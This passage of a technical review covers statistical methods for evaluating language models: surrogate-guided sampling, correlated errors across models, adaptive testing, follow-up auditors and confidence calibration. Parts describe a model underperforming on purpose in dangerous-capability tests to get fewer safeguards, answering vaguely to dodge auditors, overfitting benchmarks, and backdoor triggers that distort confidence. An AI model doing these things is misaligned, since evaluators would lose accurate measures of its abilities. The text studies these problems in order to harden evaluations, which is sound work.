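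The sampler treats a wrong label like a confident mistake, because in both cases the model gives one answer with high confidence and the answer key gives another. The 45 sentences made up at least an eighth of the model's average loss. Sampling with the 7B surrogate did slightly better than random choice, perhaps because that model was less confident about these sentences.

The filter that fixed the problem would be risky in a real evaluation. A quarter of the 45 sentences and a third of the 136 had correct labels, so the filter also deleted some sentences that the model had confidently gotten wrong. Evaluators who find items with extreme losses should recheck the labels before removing any.

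A surrogate can also simulate the missing labels. One older method scores the evaluated model against these simulated labels, so any mistakes in the surrogate go directly into the result. Berrada and colleagues found this much less reliable than weighted sampling in most of their tests. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues instead score the whole pool against a second model's answers, then use the labelled items to correct the result. If the correction is tuned well and the provisional and true estimates have a correlation of 0.7, the variance falls by about half. Mistakes that both models make weaken that correlation, but they do not bias the estimate as long as the evaluators fix the strength of the correction in advance. So far, researchers have tested the method on images and tabular data, not on language models.

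### Sampling from groups of questions

Many evaluations ask for a written answer rather than a choice from fixed labels. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried to extend the method of Berrada and colleagues to this setting by averaging the surrogate's entropy over the tokens of its answer. This worked no better than choosing questions at random. Different wordings of the same answer inflate the entropy, while overconfidence gives most questions similarly low values.

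Liu and colleagues then measured uncertainty over meanings instead of tokens, but importance weighting still failed. They attribute the failure to the weights. The questions that were hard for the surrogate differed systematically from those that were hard for the evaluated model, so some questions that were hard for the evaluated model had a low chance of selection. When the sampler drew one of these, its large weight dominated the estimate.

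Their alternative is a version of the older method of sampling within bands, known as *stratified sampling*. The bands, or strata, depend on the surrogate's answers:

1. The surrogate answers every question ten times, and the evaluators group the answers by meaning. The entropy of the groups is the *semantic entropy*. Ten answers that split 7, 2 and 1 have a semantic entropy of 0.80, and ten that agree have zero.
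2. All questions with zero entropy form one stratum. The rest go into four strata of equal size, in order of entropy.
3. The evaluators decide how many labels each stratum gets.
4. They draw questions at random within each stratum, average the evaluated model's losses there, and combine the averages in proportion to the sizes of the strata.

The result is unbiased however the pool is divided, as long as every stratum gets at least one label. No single question can have an extreme weight within its stratum.

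The classical rule for the third step is *Neyman allocation*. *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains that this rule gives each stratum labels in proportion to *N_h S_h*, the stratum's size times the standard deviation of its losses, which minimises the variance of the estimate for a fixed budget. If a model gets a share *p* of a stratum's questions right, that standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 when half of the answers are right and zero when all of them are.

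Evaluators do not know these shares in advance. Liu and colleagues substitute *p_h*, the average share of the surrogate's ten answers that agree with its most common answer, and add a constant. Dividing the number of labels *m_h* by the size of the stratum gives the sampling rate per question:

$$\frac{m_h}{N_h} \;\propto\; \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75$$

In the zero-entropy stratum, all ten answers agree on every question, so *p_h* is 1 and the rate is proportional to 0.75. The square root is at most 0.5, so no stratum has a rate above 1.25 on the same scale. Apart from rounding, the questions that look certain therefore get at least 0.75/1.25 = 60% of the highest rate. Every question also keeps at least 60% of the chance it would have in a fully random draw, the same minimum that a random share of 0.6 would guarantee.

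The constant matters most when the surrogate's predictions appear certain for much of the pool. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 questions have zero entropy, and the other four strata have 1,000 questions each, with *p_h* of 0.9, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.5. Of 1,000 labels, the formula gives about 488 to the zero-entropy stratum, compared with 600 under proportional sampling. Without the constant, that stratum would get only the one label that every stratum must have. That label would represent 6,000 questions, so a wrong answer would add 60 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

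Agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence that they are right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 attempts at each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its attempts agreed. A stratum of such questions would have a standard deviation close to the maximum of 0.5, so true Neyman allocation would sample it heavily. Without the constant, the formula of Liu and colleagues would sample it lightly.

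With 70 labels, their method had up to 28% lower squared error than choosing questions at random. It needed 22.9% fewer labels on average to reach the same error, for example 144 instead of 200 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and 22 instead of 30 on GPQA Diamond. This reduction is only in labels. The surrogate also has to answer every question in the pool ten times, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) points out that the reported budget does not include this computation.

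Raising the floor reduces precision only slightly. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, with the constant at 0.75, the squared error averaged 83.7% of the error from random choice. With the constant at 2, which raises the floor from 60% to 80%, it averaged 86.2%. Allocation based on the true standard deviations would have lowered it only to 82.8%, so with these strata, better information could reduce the error only slightly further.

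In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) turn each multiple-choice question into a true-or-false statement based on the second most probable option, so that probabilities always refer to the same two labels. On three question sets, choosing items by Llama 3.1 8B's own entropy gave nearly twice the estimation error of random choice. Their best rule cut the error by about 40%, without a second model. It averages −ln *p* over the two labels, which is the expected loss under a surrogate that always gives even odds. They describe this as giving less weight to deceptively confident answers, but the printed formula gives them more. The weight is 0.69 when the model is undecided and 6.9 when it gives one label a chance of one in a million. If they sampled by the printed formula, the gain may have come from checking confident answers more often.

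### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Liu and colleagues always paired a surrogate with a larger or stronger model from the same series, such as GPT-5.4 nano with GPT-5.4. Models with the same developer or similar training data may share blind spots, and a surrogate cannot flag a mistake that it would make just as confidently.

If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both are wrong on the same item is

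$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this identity to study models that check each other. If each model is wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of items, so the second model correctly answers 90% of the items the first gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of items, which is more than half of the first model's mistakes.

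Measured correlations among the strongest models are about that high. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the study's six frontier models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight model.

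A weaker surrogate would catch more of the evaluated model's mistakes, as the last figure suggests, but a much smaller share of the items it flagged would be mistakes. By the formula above, a second frontier model with 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56 would disagree with the evaluated model on about 6% of items. The evaluated model would be wrong on half of these, which would expose about 40% of its mistakes. The small models, which were right only 66% of the time, would expose about 55%, but they would disagree with the evaluated model on 35% of items, and it would be wrong on only one in eight of those. Choosing items at random would find a mistake in about one of every twelve.

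*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, using public results for more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer raised this agreement by 2 to 7 percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes even when they came from different developers.

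Choosing a surrogate from another developer helps, but not much. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

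Several surrogates together also add less than their number suggests. If *k* models have an average error correlation of ρ̄, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. This gives 2.2 effective votes, and no number of further models with the same correlation could bring the total above 2.6. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Some of these items may be ambiguous, since people also disagreed about many of them.

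A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that groups of three or more models can have the same pairwise correlations but different rates of joint failure, so evaluators have to measure that rate directly. Chen's 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. On each of 79 science questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one model picked the right option from a list, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on ten. A panel of five models graded the written answers,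 so some of the ten could be grading errors.

No surrogate from such a group could flag these failures by preferring the right answer, though an unsure one could still draw attention to them. If every available surrogate is confidently wrong, evaluators can rely only on the items they draw at random. If they draw half their items that way, they would need about 115 labels in total for a 95% chance of drawing at least one item from a shared blind spot that covers 5.2% of the pool.

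Some shared mistakes can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair accepted in their written answers. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which can't be distinguished from a correct pair of answers without a label.

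## What if the model's answers decide what it is asked next?

The methods described so far use probabilities to set each item's chance of selection. In an adaptive test, the evaluated model's answers directly determine the next item. A right answer leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. Exam boards have tested people this way for decades, and researchers now test language models this way so that they need fewer items.

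### How an adaptive test works

Computerised adaptive testing rests on *item response theory*, which puts the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of items on one scale. Linacre (2000), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, uses its simplest form, the Rasch model. A test-taker with ability θ gets an item of difficulty *b* right with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The scale's unit is the *logit*. A test-taker has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly if their ability equals its difficulty, a 75% chance if their ability is 1.1 logits higher, and a 95% chance if it is 3 logits higher.

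A predictable answer adds little information about ability. This information is usually measured as *Fisher information*, which in the Rasch model is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a correct answer. It peaks at 0.25 when *P* is 50% and falls to about 0.05 when *P* is 95%, so one well-matched item is worth about five that the test-taker would almost certainly pass. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so it is 0.37 logits after thirty well-matched items.

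After each answer, the test compares the number of right answers with the number expected at the current estimate, then moves the estimate by the difference divided by the total information. If all *L* items so far had a 50% chance of being answered correctly, a new success is half an answer better than expected and the total information is *L*/4, so the estimate rises by 2/*L*. *Practical adaptive testing* (Wright, 1988) gives a version simple enough for a classroom. After the *L*-th answer, the next item is 2/*L* logits harder if the answer was right and 2/*L* easier if it was wrong. The final estimate is the average difficulty of the items plus ln(*R*/*W*), for *R* right and *W* wrong answers.

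### Five early failures

Suppose a model has an ability of 2, the bank holds items with difficulties from −5 to 5, and the test starts at 0. The model fails the first five items. It may have refused them, answered in a format the grader could not read, or failed on purpose. Under Wright's rule, those five items have difficulties of 0, −2, −3, −3.7 and −4.2, and the sixth is at −4.6.

From then on, the model does its best. It has an 89% chance of getting all of the next 15 items right, because they are far too easy for it. The steps in difficulty shrink as the test goes on, so the twentieth item is still only at −2.0. The final ability estimate is −2.94 + ln(15/5) = −1.84, with a standard error of 0.52. A model with that ability would have a 2% chance of passing items that this model would actually pass half the time.

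No item with a difficulty above 0 appeared. Even without another mistake, the model would have to answer almost 150 items before reaching one at its own level. Methods that re-estimate ability from all of the model's answers recover somewhat sooner, but they start from the same five failures.

Linacre suggests occasionally asking an item from outside the estimated level, to find gaps or special knowledge. Two items at difficulty 1 would help here, because the model would have a 53% chance of passing both, while a test-taker with an ability of −1.84 would have about a 0.3% chance.

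### What happened when people tried it

People who game a test usually want a higher score. The best-known strategy for adaptive tests dates back to Wainer's *Some Practical Considerations When Converting a Linearly Administered Test* (1993) and applies when test-takers are allowed to change earlier answers. They deliberately answer every item wrong so that the test gives them only easy ones, then correct all their answers at the end.

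Whether this raises the score depends partly on how the test scores a perfect paper. Suppose the easiest items in the bank are at −3 logits. Thirty deliberate failures and 30 corrections then produce a perfect paper with an average difficulty of −2.87. Wright adjusts the formula by half an answer for perfect papers, which gives an estimated ability of 1.2. Someone whose real ability is 3 would therefore score lower by cheating. *CAT and Test-Wiseness* (Gershon and Bergstrom, 1995) found this pattern on a 30-item test. Cheating always lowered the scores of able test-takers. Less able ones could gain at most 0.2 logits, but their scores usually fell too, because a single mistake cancelled the gain.

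In *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018) simulated 10,000 test-takers on a 30-item test. The strategy of deliberately answering wrong to get easier items, then correcting the answers, worked better when every perfect paper received the same high score of 3.5. With free revision, the typical error of the ability estimate rose from 0.22 to 0.87, and able test-takers tended to gain while weak ones tended to lose. Random answers before the revision distorted the scores about as much as deliberately wrong ones. When test-takers could only revise within blocks of five items, the error fell back to 0.23.

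Studies with real people found less to worry about:

- Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999), in *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, combined simulations with live tests. Wainer's strategy raised some estimates and lowered others, depending on the scoring method, the person's ability and how well they carried it out.
- Vispoel, Hendrickson and Bleiler (2000), in *Limiting Answer Review and Change on Computerized Adaptive Vocabulary Tests*, compared no revision, revision within blocks and free revision. They found no trustworthy differences in the estimates.
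- Vispoel, Clough and colleagues (2002), in *Can Examinees Use Judgments of Item Difficulty to Improve Proficiency Estimates*, taught people to use the difficulty of items as a clue, since an easier item suggests that the previous answer was wrong. Those people gained less from revision than people who revised normally, mostly because they misjudged the difficulties.
- Vispoel, Clough and Bleiler (2005), in *A Closer Look at Using Judgments of Item Difficulty to Change Answers*, tried six such strategies. Even the best produced no average gain.

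Much of this reassurance does not carry over to language models. Wainer's strategy depends on revising earlier answers, which adaptive tests of models normally do not allow, so early failures can only lower the score. That would badly hurt a person, and Gershon and Bergstrom put the loss at 8 logits or more for someone who leaves without making the corrections. But in a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score could mean fewer safeguards for a model, and a model that underperforms on purpose would have no reason to correct its answers.

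A model can use difficulty as a clue only if it remembers the earlier questions. An agent working through a long session has that memory, but a model that gets each question in a fresh conversation doesn't. Refusing consistently requires no memory. People judge difficulty poorly, but this is weak evidence that models do too, because the items may have been in their training data.

One precaution from human testing would transfer well to tests of dangerous capabilities. *Psychometric and psychological effects of review on computerized fixed and adaptive tests* (Olea, Revuelta and colleagues, 2000) describes a certification test for clinical pathologists that tracks the share of right answers. If the share is low, the test stops getting easier and gives items at the pass mark. If a model gets few answers right, evaluators could likewise give it items at the level that would call for stronger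 safeguards.

### An adaptive benchmark for language models

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built an adaptive test called ATLAS from the recorded answers of more than 3,000 models to five public benchmarks. ATLAS extends the Rasch formula:

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* is the chance that a weak model passes it. With a *c* of 25%, the most informative item is one the model has a 68% chance of passing.

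ATLAS starts every test with an ability estimate of 0 and the item whose difficulty is closest to 0. It then repeatedly finds the five most informative items for the current estimate, picks one of them at random and updates the estimate. It stops when the standard error is small enough, but always uses at least 30 items and never more than 500.

At the strictest setting, ATLAS needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. When the estimates were converted into percentages of right answers, the errors were 2.0 and 2.4 points, so the main benefit of ATLAS was that it needed fewer items. It was less accurate for newer models. On ARC, a set of science questions, its average error was 0.084 in an ordinary test and 0.126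 for models released after those used to estimate item difficulty.

The ATLAS formula accounts for lucky guesses but has no term for a model that gives a wrong answer when it could give the right one. Li and colleagues discuss memorised questions, which raise scores, and ATLAS spreads its choices across the question bank so that no small set becomes familiar. But the ATLAS experiments replayed answers that models had already given to the full benchmarks, so no model could react to the order of the questions. *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* describes a medical benchmark that picks its first question at random. This protects only that question, because the model's answers determine all later choices.

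*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) considers strategic answers by testing *person-fit statistics*, which measure how surprising a pattern of answers is, for example when a model passes hard items and fails easy ones. They flagged models that underperformed selectively but largely missed models that underperformed uniformly. Uniform underperformance lowered the ability estimate instead, which evaluators can notice only if they have an honest result to compare it with.

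An adaptive test also makes person-fit statistics less able to detect unusual answer patterns. Linacre notes that test-takers rarely see items far enough from their estimated level to reveal guessing or carelessness. In the example above, success on a hard item would have been the clearest sign that something was wrong, but the early failures kept the test from presenting hard items.

### Auditors that ask follow-up questions

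A language model can also act as the examiner and write new questions based on the replies. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, developed a method for this with two helper models:

1. The evaluated model answers a fixed set of questions and writes out its reasoning.
2. An evaluator model receives some of those questions and answers, with notes on which answers were wrong. It forms a hypothesis about the evaluated model's weaknesses and writes a question to test it.
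3. A judge model checks that the question is valid and hard enough. Depending on the subject, it rejects 40% to 70% of them. A separate check removes questions that are too similar to earlier ones, since repeats would overstate the failure rate.
4. The evaluated model answers the new question, and the evaluator revises its hypothesis.

The models were from the GPT-4o generation. In legal reasoning, GPT-4o-mini had trouble with contract clauses that had several exceptions or that looked alike but meant different things. In a test of online harassment, it was more likely to write abusive messages if the request came with a role such as researcher or professional critic. Many of the questions also worked on other models. Twenty people checked 20 of the factual questions, and a majority agreed with the judge model on each one, although the checkers agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

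The evaluator's questions became significantly harder when it knew which of the model's answers were wrong, and harder still when it could read the reasoning behind the mistakes. A model that gives short answers without reasoning would therefore probably face easier questions than an equally weak model that shows its reasoning, and so look better.

In an open conversation, a bland reply can end a line of questioning. Suppose a fault shows up in 10% of a model's replies on some topic, independently each time. Asking twenty questions on the topic would have an 88% chance of exposing it, but an auditor who moves on after two unremarkable replies would have only a 19% chance. This can happen even if the model isn't hiding anything, but it would be more likely with a model that answers vaguely whenever a topic is sensitive. Evaluators can limit the problem by fixing a minimum number of questions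 per topic in advance and by continuing some randomly chosen lines of questioning regardless of the replies.

Fixed tests miss these faults altogether, which is a good reason to look for them with adaptive auditors. The evaluator model wrote the contract questions that exposed GPT-4o-mini only after seeing that model's mistakes. On 30 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, giving the evaluator related attacks that had already succeeded raised the success rate by 17% over giving it random examples. But the share of failures among questions written to cause failures does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, and finding few faults is weak evidence of safety if the model's replies gave the auditor little to follow up on.

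### When the test gives feedback

Adaptive tests also give the test-taker information, since an easier question suggests that the last answer was wrong. One such hint matters little, but hints matter more when someone uses test results to improve a system and then retests it on the same items.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves that one bit of feedback per round is enough to raise a measured score with no real improvement. The proof considers a search process that proposes programs. In each round, it learns only whether a program scored at least as well as a fixed reference program on a pool of *N* test cases. The programs must be able to recognise what type of case they are running on, and there are *m* equally common types. The search then works as follows:

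1. It sorts the types into pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does better than the reference by σ points on one type and worse by σ points on the other. On new cases, the two effects cancel.
2. By chance, the pool usually contains more cases of one type than of the other. The one-bit reply tells the search which type is more common.
3. After *m*/2 rounds, the search builds a final program that favours the more common type in every pair.

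If the pool has five cases of one type and three of the other, with *N* = 48 and σ = 50 points, favouring the first type adds 2 × 50/48, or about 2 points. The final program's true average is exactly the same as the reference's, but its expected measured gain is

$$\text{expected gain} \ge \frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

With 48 cases of 12 types, six bits of feedback guarantee an average gain of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In simulations the gain was about 14 points.

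Gallego also proves an upper limit that grows with the square root of the ratio of bits to *N*. To certify the result of a ten-round search to within 10 points at 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 530 test cases if each round returned one bit, and about 67,000 if each returned full numerical scores.

In the accompanying experiments, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics processors, and the search kept each version that scored better. Of 53 programs that beat their starting version, 16 showed no comparable gain on a configuration the search had never measured. Two of those had reached the limits of the hardware. Most of the others were overfitted to the measured configurations, although nobody had told the models to game the test. One program by Opus 4.7 ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but 10% slower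 than the original on the new one. These results show that such gaming happens in practice, but they do not test the one-bit case, because the models received detailed scores in every round.

Keeping the final test secret helps only if it cannot be guessed during the search. Three of the task descriptions had accidentally named the hidden configuration, and some models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the names and repeated the runs, that code disappeared. One program by GPT-5.5 had been 2.3 times as fast as the original on the hidden configuration, but the program from the repeated run was 32% slower than the original. Even with no disclosure in its run, another program covered a hidden setting because that setting was a public standard. Gallego therefore recommends drawing the final test from a range too large to list, such as unusual problem sizes, and measuring both correctness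 and performance on it.

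## Can confidence mislead while the answers stay the same?

An evaluation that relies on a model's confidence can go wrong even if none of the model's answers change. Suppose two models give the same 10,000 answers with different confidence levels. Their accuracy is identical, but a team that checks the least confident answers would check different items for each model and could reach different conclusions about the models.

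### Token probability, stated confidence and agreement

Evaluators can get a confidence level from a language model in several ways. *Token probability* is the probability the model computes for the tokens of its answer. Outsiders can read it only if the developer gives them access. *Stated confidence* is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. *Agreement* is the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer, so a model that picks option B in 45 of 50 attempts has an agreement of 90%.

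A model's token probability and its stated confidence often differ for the same answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 between the two in four models. Stated confidence was the worse predictor of whether an answer was right.

Token probability also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and measured their probabilities in different contexts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. They tested five small open models on four datasets, and in 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, this change of context reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated. The evaluators' choice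 of context can therefore make the same answer look doubtful or fairly safe.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Evaluators sort the answers into bands by confidence, often ten bands of equal width. In each band they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

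$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in band *b*, and *N* is the total.

In the earlier pool of 10,000 items, the model was always wrong on 200 items that it seemed sure about. Suppose its confidence is 99% on those 200, as it is on the 7,800 sure items that it usually gets right. Of the 8,000 items in this top band, it gets about 7,722 right, or 96.5%, which is 2.5 points below its stated confidence. On the 2,000 doubtful items, confidence and accuracy are both 64%, so the gap is zero. Since the top band holds 80% of the pool, the ECE is 2.0 points. A model that was overconfident by two points on every item would have the same ECE without always failing on any group of items.

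Errors within a band can also cancel out. If the model got all of the 7,800 items right and all of the 200 wrong, and gave every item a confidence of 97.5%, its ECE would be zero, because 7,800 is 97.5% of 8,000.

Some evaluators also report the gap in the worst band, which can reveal problems that the average hides. For example, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists average errors of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, among the lowest of the models tested, but worst-band errors of 0.5 and 0.75. In the pool, though, the worst band is off by only 2.5 points, because it contains thousands of right answers as well as the 200 mistakes. The mistakes would stand out only in a band of their own. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, used a separate band for answers with a confidence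 of exactly 100%. If the model claimed 100% on the 200 mistakes and 99% on the rest, that band would have a gap of 100 points.

### How well calibrated are recent models?

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death and gave the chance that the guess was close. For guesses within one year, the stated chance averaged 34%, but the true chance was about 10%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average expected calibration error of 3.7 points on this test, compared with 15.0 for the others.

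Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored them with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random among the four options while always claiming 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

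*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tested agents on 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Confidence this uniform gives evaluators little help in choosing which answers to check, even if they correct for the overconfidence. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on answers with at least 90% confidence, but only 13 of its 20 answers with confidence in the 80s were right. The sample is small, and the true gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller because the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong.

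Agreement is no safer, as Ding's results for GPT-4.1 have already shown. A model that agrees with itself more often is not always more accurate. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 had higher average agreement than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (89% against 82%), but its most common answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). Ding also used the smaller model to compare agreement with stated confidence on 50 of these questions. The expected calibration error was 30 points for agreement and 32 for stated confidence, although the model gave a usable confidence figure on only 39 of the 50.

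Reasoning can make agreement more misleading. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. With reasoning on, the models made fewer mistakes, but two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. This happened in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model.

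Althoubi also found that, in the smaller model, a high token probability tended to indicate a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong answer with reasoning on. With reasoning on, evaluators who checked the least probable answers would find fewer mistakes than if they chose answers at random.

### Does confidence affect what a model does?

Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. The token probabilities from the first round, corrected for overconfidence, predicted which questions the model would decline in the second. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. Adding the model's stated confidence improved the prediction, so the two measures contain partly different information.

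To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, researchers altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, pushing them towards a pattern typical of high or low confidence. The unaltered model declined 28.2% of the questions. It declined 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. In a statistical analysis, shifts in confidence between the answers and the option to decline accounted for about two thirds of the effect.

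Of the questions it answered, Gemma got 59.2% right at the low-confidence setting and 53.7% at the high-confidence setting. But as a share of all questions, correct answers rose from about 20% to about 50%, so a test that counts declined questions as failures would make the less confident version look far less capable.

### Changing confidence without changing answers

Someone who controls a model can deliberately change its confidence. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. If its model reports low confidence for these people, the lender can put them through a lengthy review and blame the model's uncertainty.

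They prove that such a model always exists. A classifier computes a score for each label, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. For any ordinary feed-forward network, and any region defined by ranges of the input features, there is an altered network with two properties:

- Outside the region, its outputs are exactly the same as before.
- Inside the region, each logit is higher by a fixed amount, zero or more, which the model's owner can choose freely for each label.

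If the owner raises only the logit of the label the network already prefers, the network's confidence increases and its answer cannot change. Raising another label's logit lowers the confidence, and changes the answer if that logit becomes the highest. For example, if two labels have logits of 4.6 and 0, the network is 99% confident in the first. Raising the second logit to 4.2 lowers that confidence to 60% without changing the answer. The same increase would reverse an answer that started at 90% confidence. The proof therefore guarantees that nothing changes outside the region, but answers inside it may still change.

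In the experiments, the answers inside the region barely changed. Rabanser and colleagues took one network that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans and lowered its confidence for applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. This group made up 2.2% of the data. Accuracy went from 93.6% to 93.7% for the group and from 91.7% to 91.8% overall. An accuracy check would not have revealed a problem, but the ECE rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points. All of these experiments lowered confidence, although the proof also covers raising it.

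Language models can be altered in a similar way. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, modified four open models so that a trigger in the prompt spread their probabilities more evenly across the options of a multiple-choice question without changing the top answer. With the simplest trigger, uncertainty rose on every test question in three of the models and on 97.2% of questions in the fourth. The effect carried over to medical questions, but in one model it occurred on only 57% of them.

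Stated confidence can be changed without access to the model. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, made small changes to prompts, such as synonyms and typing errors, and lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%. Most of the defences they tried did not help or made things worse. Many of the answers changed too, so these results show that stated confidence is fragile, but not that it can change while the answers stay the same. The main tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, which are now old.

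These experiments show that unchanged accuracy is no evidence that a model's confidence is sound. In all of them, people caused the distortion by altering the model or its input, so the results do not show that a model would distort its confidence without such intervention.

### False confidence and false doubt

The more extreme a model's false confidence is, the better it hides faults. If the model gave the 200 always-wrong items a confidence of 99%, the square-root rule from active testing would treat them like the other items the model is sure of, and a sample of 1,000 labels would include about ten of them. With the near-certainty of the earlier example, the sample would usually include none.

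When a model reports too much doubt about good answers, too much of the checking goes to them. Suppose there is no hidden group, and the model's confidence is accurate except on 2,000 answers, where it reports a 36% chance of error and the true chance is 1%. Of 1,000 labels, about 400 would go to these answers. The remaining 6,000 answers that the model is sure about would get about 200 labels instead of 300. With 100 labels, the standard error would rise from 1.8 to 2.2 points, which is still better than choosing answers to label at random.

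The harm is greater if the team checks the least confident answers first. If the model gave its lowest confidence to 1,000 answers with a true error rate of 1%, a budget of 1,000 checks would go entirely to them. The team would find about ten mistakes and check none of the 2,000 answers that are wrong 36% of the time.

### Calibration audits

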